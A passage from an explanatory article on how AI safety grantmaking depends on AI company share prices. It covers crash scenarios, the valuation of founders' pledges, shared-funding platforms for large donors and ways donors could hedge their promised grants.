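Only the money in the first and last rows is mainly for safety, and it totals about $2 billion. Other AI companies and smaller donors would add an unknown amount. Hazell expected grantmakers to soon direct potentially "multiple billions" of dollars a year to AI safety, but that would still leave a large gap unless governments or companies paid much more.

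### If AI shares fall

Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. Austin Chen works at the funding platform Manifund and wrote the questions for an AI safety strategy summit in October. One commenter got an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude and said they would have guessed higher themselves. This is one model's guess, but even a 10% chance matters to an organisation that has promised its staff several years of work.

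Chen worries that if AI companies lost value, most of the field's funders would lose money at the same time. AI company employees and the OpenAI Foundation obviously would, and Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn also have much of their wealth in AI. Stan similarly argues that funding for independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth.

An 80% fall would cut the three holdings from $317 billion to about $63 billion. At 10% a year, they would provide $6.3 billion for all causes, which wouldn't cover a $7.5 billion programme even if all of it went to safety. Smaller price changes also make a large difference. Terrats (2026) reported in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* that Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within a week of the listing. By December 4 they were about 45% above the offer price, which would make the founders'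 pledge worth $162 billion.

Another of Chen's commenters suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would then be less valuable. If shares fell because AI had stopped improving, researchers would have more time. By the same logic, AI shares would be worth most when progress was fastest and safety research most urgent, so they could be a sensible investment for a safety donor.

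But shares can fall while AI keeps improving. Competition could drive down prices, or investors could decide that data centres cost too much. Chen imagines the government shutting down Anthropic in favour of a rival's AI. In each case safety researchers would lose much of their funding without gaining any time. A crash could also make people who had warned about AI look foolish, which would make it harder to replace the lost donations with public money.

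New donors reduce the dependence on Coefficient Giving, but if most of them work for AI companies, funding will still depend on the value of AI shares. Lightcone Commons, a new platform for large donors, lets them use the same expert evaluators and split the cost of projects they all like. If one donor gives $9 million in a round and another gives $1 million, they pay 90% and 10% of a grant that both support. This addresses the common problem that each donor would rather wait for somebody else to pay. But donors commit nothing in advance and can leave at any time, so a research group can't count on them for next year's salaries.

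Donors could make the money safer by selling some of their AI shares once they're allowed to and setting aside the proceeds for grants they have already promised. They would miss further gains if the shares kept rising. The founders of a listed company can't sell tens of billions of dollars of shares quickly without lowering the price, so their largest pledges will probably depend on the share price for years.

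Funding is more secure in some of the six fields than in others. Governments pay for most public health preparations, and businesses buy cybersecurity to protect themselves. Alignment, interpretability, AI control and AI verification rely much more on AI companies and a few philanthropists. Verification would be the cheapest of these to protect. Milton suggests an opening commitment of £10 million a year, and ten years at that rate would cost about $133 million. If a donor put that money in government bonds now, the field's engineers would still have jobs if AI shares collapsed.
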